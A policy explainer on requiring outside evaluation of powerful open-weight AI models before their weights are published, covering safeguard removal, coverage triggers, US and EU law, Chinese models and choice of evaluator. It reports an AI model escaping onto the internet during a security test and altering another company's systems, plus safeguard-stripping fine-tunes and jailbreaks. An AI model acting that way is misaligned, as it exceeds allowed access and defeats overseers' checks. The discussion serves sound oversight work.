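# Designing mandatory third-party evaluation before open-weight AI models are released

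## What an open-weight release is and why a prior check is proposed

Mandatory third-party evaluation before open-weight release is a proposed legal duty for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An outside body would have to test a powerful model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before the developer published its trained parameters for anyone to download. No such duty appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. Several proposals in the US Congress come close, but their sponsors are concerned with powerful models in general, and open-weight models are a special and rather awkward case.

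### Weights, fine-tuning and two kinds of release

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text a user types. To train the model, a developer starts with arbitrary weights, has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights, which are kept as an ordinary computer file. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The most capable models need far more space but can be copied the same way.

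Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to install safeguards, meaning training or filters intended to make the model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. A law firm might use the same procedure to teach a model its house style. Fine-tuning requires the weights, some examples and far less computing power than the original training run, so anyone who holds the weights can undo the developer's choices.

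A developer can keep the weights file to itself and have customers send text to its servers, through a website or a programming interface, and get answers back. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an undated post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, describes how this control lets the company put content filters around the model, decide who gets access and enforce rules on use. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up all of these controls by uploading the file to a public site, where anyone may download, run and alter it.

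"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", since a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as a staged release, in which a developer gives access to one group after another and watches what happens before publishing the weights.

### Why the check would come before publication

Nobody can recall published weights. A developer can close the download page, which the UK AI Security Institute thinks still slows the spread, or release a safer replacement and hope that users switch, but neither step deletes copies people have already downloaded. If a tester finds a serious problem a month after launch, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day. If the weights are public, the discovery provides a warning and perhaps some time for defenders to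 prepare. Almost all of a test's preventive value therefore depends on running it before publication.

Users can also remove the safeguards. If a developer ships a filter alongside the model, users can choose not to run it. Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to remove. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to defeat even current tamper-resistance methods. Removing dangerous material from the training data withstands tampering better in the institute's experiments, though its staff say no current technique offers a hard guarantee. An evaluator who tests only the model as shipped may badly underestimate what people could do with a modified version.

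Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and offered it through an early-access programme instead. It could not have restricted access this way if it had published the weights before discovering the capability.

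This argument about timing does not establish how much harm any given release would do. That depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If comparable weights already circulate, blocking one more set prevents little harm. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in the policy options chapter of a July 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), makes a similar point about other countries. It notes that the risks will persist whatever the US government does if other capable countries let their developers publish weights. Evidence on the size of the risk was thin at the time. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that none of the small studies then available had measured how much a model trained on, for example,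 virology papers would add to bioweapons development. Models have improved a great deal since, so that gap in the evidence is a poor guide to the risk now.

### What openness provides

Publishing a model's weights brings benefits that a hosted model cannot fully match, and requiring tests first would add some delay and cost.

Research is the clearest example of how open weights help. A scientist cannot trace how a model arrives at an answer, or test whether a safeguard survives tampering, through a chat window. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that publishes open models, told NTIA that open weights allow far more people to work on safety than the small number at industry labs. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, cited researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to cut the computing power needed to fine-tune it for new tasks by a factor of ten.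 The argument is stronger because so much of the field is concentrated in companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

Open weights also help competition, because a small firm can download a model instead of paying to train one. Stability AI, which publishes image models, made this argument to NTIA, and the UK AI Security Institute agrees that open models reduce market concentration. A compulsory test could reduce competition. When OpenAI called for one in June 2026, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed the call to business interest as well as safety concern. It argued that reviews by a US agency would favour large, well-funded companies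 and might shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

Open weights also give users local control. Someone who runs a model on their own machines sends no data to the developer, can keep the same version for years and does not lose access when the developer retires it. A hospital with confidential records, or a government wary of foreign suppliers, may care more about this than about price.

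The National Association of Manufacturers told NTIA that published weights let outsiders examine a model independently, confirm that it suits its purpose and look for weaknesses. This complicates the case for a prior check, because many of the people best placed to find a flaw get the weights only on the day of publication, when it is too late to take them back. How much they can find also depends on the developer's documentation, which varies dramatically in detail, according to a separate comment from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

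Much of this evidence consists of letters to a government consultation. Several are from organisations that publish open models or build on them, and few contain measurements. The mechanisms are still plain enough. NTIA added that the loss depends on the type and size of the restriction. A month's test of a few very capable models would reduce openness much less than a ban on publishing.

### The existing testing bodies

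The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the United States government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration reorganised it. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, as Hatheway notes, and looks largely at national-security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and The Decoder reported that by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit new models before release. Congress has not yet established the office in law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a June 2026 discussion draft would have done so, with $300 million over three years.

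The safeguards team at its British counterpart, UK AISI, has run experiments on open-weight models with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The team considers training data curation and full-access audits, in which the auditor gets the weights and can modify them, the two most important tools for managing open-weight risk.

A mandatory evaluation by such a body differs from self-testing and from a licence. In self-testing, the developer tests its own model and judges the results while under pressure to release it quickly. Under a licensing system, release is unlawful until an authority permits it. A mandatory evaluation only requires the developer to let an outsider test the model before release; lawmakers must decide separately what happens after a bad result. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal is for a mandatory evaluation, which CAISI would have to carry out on the most powerful models before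 release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out in its comments that CAISI could not block a model and that a developer could release it once a deadline had passed. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to finish on time. The categories can also overlap. A drug company, for example, runs its own clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and still needs the agency's approval to sell the drug.

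### Where US law stands

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*.

The NTIA report came between the two. Its staff weighed three policies for "dual-use foundation models", roughly the large general-purpose models that could also serve military or criminal ends. The government could restrict publication through prohibitions, export controls, compulsory staged release or official review before the weights are released. It could build the capacity to evaluate models continuously and respond when one looked dangerous, at considerable public expense. Or it could accept openness, even subsidise it, and leave industry and researchers largely responsible for detecting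 risks. A mandatory test before publication combines elements of the first two policies, because it produces the information needed for monitoring and does so at the last point when a restriction can still work.

NTIA also recorded two objections to restricting open weights that drafters still have to answer. The first is that badly scoped rules miss real harms, since people make AI-generated child sexual abuse images with open models far too small to count as dual-use. The second, raised by several commenters, is that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disputes that a general right to publish weights exists.

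Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 sets out the current federal position. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". It also required agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reported that a May draft had given the government 90 days. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies completed the framework on schedule.

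Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section may serve to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the release of new models. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but it does not bind Congress.

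The scheme fits open-weight releases poorly, even when a developer volunteers. The benchmark covers cyber capabilities but not biology. The 30 days are counted back from a release to trusted partners, a stage that a developer who publishes directly to the public may not have.

It is disputed how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is their reading of how officials behave, and it contradicts the text of the order. The White House also has a nonbinding accord with the leading labs, whose executives agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

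State laws are firmer but have different aims. *United States*, a November 2026 survey by the lawyer Tam, lists laws in three states. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its rules, and a company can pass one even if no outsider tested a particular set of weights before publication.

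The bills that would go further were all at an early stage on 4 December 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.
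- The American AI Security Act would require NSA review before deployment. Its sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and it went to two House committees, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues count it among the strongest and most comprehensive bills so far.
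- The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, is a discussion draft. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, published an outline on 19 November in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

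The introduced bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they become law before then, though members can reintroduce them in the next Congress. The new Congress may be more receptive to them, since Democrats lead or co-lead all four bills listed above. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after November's elections. A new bill would still need the signature of the president who signed section 3(c), or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

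## Deciding which releases must be evaluated

A law that requires testing before publication has to define its covered models, the ones that must be tested. Most published models are small, old or lightly altered copies of something else. The Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba alone has 151,448 derivatives on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. No evaluator could test every published model, and few would be worth testing. The definition has to cover only a small number of releases, and developers need to know whether a model is covered early enough to arrange a test before launch.

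### Four possible triggers

Existing AI laws mostly rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ in California's frontier AI law. A developer chooses N and D before reserving the chips, so it knows months ahead whether the law will apply, which is more notice than any other trigger gives.

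Compute is a much weaker guide to danger for models derived from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes as an efficient way to recreate some of the stronger model's capabilities. The new model's training compute can fall far below a threshold that the stronger model exceeded. Further training on a narrow subject, such as finding software flaws, can also add a dangerous skill for a small fraction of the original cost. If the law counts the original model's compute towards the derivative's total, every hobbyist who adapts a large model becomes a regulated developer. If it doesn't, someone can build a specialised hacking model on another company's weights and release it without evaluation. The European Commission's guidelines take a middle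 course by generally making a company responsible for a model it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule would still miss the hacking model, because training on a narrow subject can take far less compute than that.

A revenue test is the easiest to apply, since every company knows last year's figure. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares universities and start-ups, but it works poorly for open-weight models because their developers give them away. According to a joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China (2026), leading Chinese developers run heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. Spending on training would be a better measure, but subsidies hide the true cost and a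 regulator would struggle to audit a foreign lab's accounts. Business size is probably a better basis for deciding which developers pay a fee than for deciding which must have their models evaluated.

A capability trigger measures danger more directly, but which models it covers depends heavily on the measurement used. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall but never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can take over the target. The leading models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 also attempted a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and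 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 would therefore fall outside a law triggered by code execution on ExploitBench but be covered by one triggered by completing the network attack at least once.

A developer also cannot know a model's score until the model exists. It can estimate the score from smaller versions, but late training and better tools around the model can change it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than its developer's technical report suggested. Developers currently have a commercial reason to report high scores. If a high score triggered a mandatory evaluation, some would have a reason to report low ones. The regulator would therefore need to run at least a short screening test itself.

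The remaining option is to compare a model with what people can already get. OpenAI did this voluntarily in 2025 before it published gpt-oss. Its staff trained the model to perform malicious tasks, compared the result with existing open and closed models, and concluded that it posed no greater danger. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the baseline for this comparison keeps changing and that no outsider oversaw the comparison.

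The lead among open-weight models changes quickly. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published on 16 June 2026, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Kimi K3 overtook it on the hacking tests within weeks, scoring 32 percent on ExploitBench against GLM-5.2's 24. By 17 September, CAISI was calling Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far (quoted in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). But if the law required evaluation only when a model was much stronger than the last, a run of modest steps could add up to a large increase without a single evaluation. One careless release would also raise the threshold for everyone after it.

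Legislators could limit the drift by fixing a dated list of reference models and adding an absolute ceiling. The list should probably leave out closed models, or count them with their safeguards on, because ordinary users can't switch those safeguards off as CAISI does when it tests American models. If scores for the reference models were published, a developer could compare its own model with them well before launch. The regulator would also get some warning, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. The Manhattan Institute, citing UK AISI, puts the general lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025.

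A workable statute would probably combine several of these triggers. It could require developers to give notice when training begins if a model exceeds a compute threshold, set low enough to include some models that turn out to be harmless. A capability screen near the end of training would then identify the models that need a full evaluation, and the regulator could designate a model that used little compute but scored well. Petropoulos and colleagues want release conditions to become stricter as capability rises, until some weights are released only to verified users.

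### The August 2026 exemption

The voluntary US framework that the June executive order called for covers only models that meet a capability threshold, and it exempts all open-weight models. White House officials described it to AI executives on 4 August 2026. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities would submit them for testing. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by the Straits Times, that Chinese open-weight models were exempt too, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption for Politico.

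Much of this comes from unnamed people because, as *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports, the White House has no plans to publish the framework. The framework's wording may also be loose. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of the American coverage, reports that companies and officials might disagree about what "state of the art" means, and that open models could face review later if their capabilities jumped.

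None of these accounts gives an official reason for the exemption. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said around the same time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The technology industry had objected to talk of restricting open models, and President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in less than two months. Any of these could have influenced the decision, but the public evidence does not show which did.

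Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is dated 24 July, eleven days before the meeting. It has more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories defend open weights on the familiar grounds of access, competition and customers' control. They concede "real and distinct risks" but add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

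In most of the letter, the signatories argue against prohibition, and a mandatory test is not a prohibition. They also endorse rigorous evaluation. But mandatory testing conflicts with their warning against "premature restrictions" and their request to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". A test before release is meant to prevent harm, so it can only rely on demonstrated capabilities. OpenAI, which had called for compulsory testing in June, evidently saw no contradiction.

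MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, traces the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. Their target, he says, was a set of threatened export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models, and the campaign overshot. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse them from testing. His best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and under the exemption that decision alone would take the model out of review. (The example is a little less tidy than it looks, since Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's closed models might escape the framework anyway.)

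An evaluator can measure what an open model is able to do without its safeguards, and that result stays useful after release. Critics say that testing the safeguards themselves is pointless because users can remove them, but this objection doesn't apply to tests of the model's abilities. The House Committee on Homeland Security puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This understates the difference, because a company that hosts its own model can watch for such attempts and close the account.

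### The European rule

The EU AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is in this class once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold.

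Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless the model carries systemic risk. If it does, they have the same duties as closed developers: they must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The House committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Such licences would probably not qualify as free and open-source.

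The European Act does not require third-party evaluation, because it allows developers to run the tests themselves. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. The Act is still a useful precedent for deciding which releases to cover, because it shows that a legislature can favour open publication for ordinary models and withdraw that favour at a stated level of risk.

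### Developers outside the country

The harder problem for an American law is that many leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. By April, Chinese labs' models handled more than 45 percent of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. If the law applied only to American companies, evaluators would examine American models while stronger Chinese ones were released without evaluation. The delay from evaluation might also push a few more users toward Chinese models.

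A relative trigger removes part of this objection. It would exempt American models that are no more dangerous than the Chinese weights already in circulation, and cover those that are more dangerous. Frontier Chinese models would still be exempt, and there are four main proposals for covering them.

MacCarthy would make compliance with safety rules a condition of access to the US market for every model, foreign or domestic. Existing measures restrict models based on their origin rather than test results. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical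 infrastructure. Congress could rewrite such rules to allow any model that has clearance, which would give foreign developers a reason to submit their models for evaluation.

Large companies would probably respond to the threat. Cursor, a coding platform that built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, has told the committees it may phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, though no law requires it to. But a company can rename and adapt a downloaded model until its origin is hard to trace. The threat is even weaker against a developer with little American business to lose. Z.ai continued to publish weights after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts what US firms may sell it. The threat also does little to stop attackers, who are not customers. The House committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean financial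 institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

Duties on intermediaries would control access to the weights more directly. MacCarthy points out that people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A statute could forbid these companies to host a covered model without clearance. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks this futile because weights spread worldwide in minutes and bad actors abroad would download them. Peng is right about determined attackers, but the effect on everyone else could be large, since most businesses will not fetch a file from an obscure foreign mirror and the biggest models need hardware that few people own. Cloud companies can easily drop a model from their own catalogue, but a customer who rents bare machines can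 load any weights without telling them. To stop that, the law would have to make cloud companies inspect their customers' work, which is much more intrusive.

CAISI can also test Chinese models after release, without anyone's permission, because it can download the weights like everyone else. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in 2025, and CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the same month it came out. The main results so far are these:

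| Model | CAISI's assessment | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | 2025 | Behind US models on performance, cost and security; the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, against 8% for US models | NIST; Manhattan Institute |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models | The Decoder |
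| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Overall level of GPT-5.2 (December 2025); cyber level of Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Above GLM-5.2 on cyber, well below the leading US models; safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model to date | Fasano and colleagues |

CAISI's comparisons have a political side. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The Decoder noted that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap between the United States and China when CAISI reported that the gap was widening. However, the July finding on GLM-5.2 was unflattering to American firms, which is some evidence that the testers report what they measure.

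The timing of these evaluations is a bigger limitation. CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2 only after the model had been out for 22 days, by which time anyone who wanted the weights could have downloaded them. Japan's AI Safety Institute published results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October, finding that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Late results can still help defenders set priorities and help hosts decide which models to refuse. They also provide the reference scores that a relative trigger needs.

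For once, government testers published their assessment of a model before its weights were due. Moonshot opened a hosted version of Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the joint assessment appeared on 23 July. The testers had this window only because Moonshot chose to stagger the launch. They could run only some of their cyber evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. In August, Z.ai similarly held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, still got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests using simple techniques. A law could try to make the interval compulsory by forbidding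 American hosts to carry new weights until a set number of days after a hosted launch, although a foreign developer could still upload them elsewhere.

The remaining option is international agreement. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as they already do against online scam centres, and that exempting open models gives up leverage in negotiations. Z.ai seems very unlikely to hand unpublished weights to an American agency. It is more plausible that each government would test its own developers' models against a shared list of dangerous capabilities, though each would have to trust the other's results. Beijing may come to want some control for its own reasons. The House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

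### Trading an antitrust exemption for tested releases

The Manhattan Institute responds to the same Chinese lead with a plan for American labs to compete. The labs are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect rivals that cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the institute's plan, a lab that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

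This makes coverage voluntary. A lab that has accepted the safe harbour's terms knows that its scheduled releases need evaluation, so nobody has to estimate compute or argue about benchmark scores. But a developer with no use for the safe harbour would not have to submit its models for evaluation. That includes every Chinese lab and, quite possibly, an American start-up that publishes all its weights and has little to fear from distillation. The plan could therefore supplement a general duty to evaluate but would be a poor replacement for one.

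The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluator, since a failed test would leave the lab behind on its commitments. The institute admits that the target is narrow, because each model must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. GLM-5.3 has probably narrowed it further, since an American rival would need to match it at ordinary work but not at building attacks. The House committee reports an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 builds complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

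## Choosing the evaluator: government institutes or accredited private labs

A government body such as CAISI, UK AISI or the NSA could run the required tests, or developers could hire private labs licensed by the government. Congress has proposals of both kinds. The American AI Security Act would give the job to the NSA, while the FRONTIER Act relies on private evaluators called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes another proposal for government testing, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, under which high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

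In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) compares CAISI with IVOs and would accept either, as long as someone is required to decide whether a model is safe to release. The choice matters more than that suggests, because the two kinds of evaluator are likely to fail in different ways.

### Government and private testers compared

Government testers can see classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps usually defeat people who try, and some of that knowledge is secret. Intelligence agencies also know of unpublished software flaws, so they can check whether a model finds them unaided. Sexton expects access to such material to be more cumbersome for private companies. Defence contractors get access by using cleared staff and approved buildings, but a new testing lab would not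 have these at first.

Technical skill is harder to rank. UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 was serious work. Private labs can pay closer to industry salaries, and some already test models before release. One is METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks. The NSA is strong on hacking but has no comparable reputation in biology. Probably no single body is best at all three of cyberattacks, virology and removing safeguards. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, but the IVO stays fully responsible for the result.

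Nobody knows how many private firms could do the work, and the bill's drafters were evidently not sure that a market would appear. The deadline for hiring an IVO starts to run only when the first licensed IVO has capacity to take a client, and Congress's auditors would have to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

Sexton favours private evaluators on grounds of speed. He says new frontier models appear every few months, whereas agencies like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, and he cites a sunscreen ingredient long used in Europe and Asia. The comparison is a little unfair to government testers. CAISI assessed both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 within weeks of their launch. The drug agency is slow largely because it waits for clinical trials and then makes a binding decision, whereas an AI institute is more likely to be slow because it has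 too few staff to handle several models at once. A private lab with fee income can hire more people, though experienced evaluators are scarce for everyone.

A government tester does not depend on developers for revenue, but it needs their cooperation as long as testing is voluntary, since a company that disliked a report could stop submitting models. Making testing mandatory would end that dependence. It would do less to make a private lab independent, because the lab would still have to win the developer's next contract. Sexton warns that independent verification organizations (IVOs) could become rubber stamps if the law is badly designed, because the developers they audit would pay them.

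Private labs have the advantage when the pressure comes from politicians. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in effect suspended access worldwide. Sexton says the order was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had told administration officials who took no part in the earlier safety evaluations. He says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and he wonders whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War played a part. The administration later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed. Sexton offers no proof of a political motive, but a developer whose release depended on such officials would have good reason to worry.

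A private lab is less directly exposed to this kind of pressure, though the government still grants its licence and can take it away.

Courts and Congress have more control over a government agency than over a private lab. Under ordinary administrative law, an agency must give reasons for a binding decision, and a court can set aside an arbitrary one. A private lab answers mainly to its client and its licensor. The FRONTIER Act forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the civil penalties in the same section apply to developers, so the IVO mostly risks losing its licence. The bill also shields IVOs from most lawsuits and exempts their reports from freedom-of-information requests.

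Under the US constitution, Congress cannot give binding regulatory power to a private body unless a government agency supervises it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone-subsidy programme with a private administrator, partly because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. A private lab could therefore test a model and report on it, but a government official would probably have to make any decision to block its release.

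### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed American scheme for private evaluators. This description follows the July 2026 text.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, would license and oversee the IVOs. An earlier version of the bill, the June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, gave the licensing to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Both officials sit within the Commerce Department, but CAISI's director is better placed to recognise a poor test because CAISI tests models itself, whereas the Under Secretary would have to rely on others for that expertise. The bill provides for panels of outside experts to advise on granting and revoking licences.

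Only a "very large frontier developer" would have to retain an IVO. To qualify, a company must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates must also together have had gross revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. Meta, which plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, would almost certainly qualify. A start-up that publishes all its models probably would not, even if they were highly capable.

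The IVO assesses the company more than any particular model. It examines the company's written safety framework, its governance, and how it monitors risks and responds to those it finds. The IVO must judge whether these achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is broadly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The IVO reports at least every six months and has access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems.

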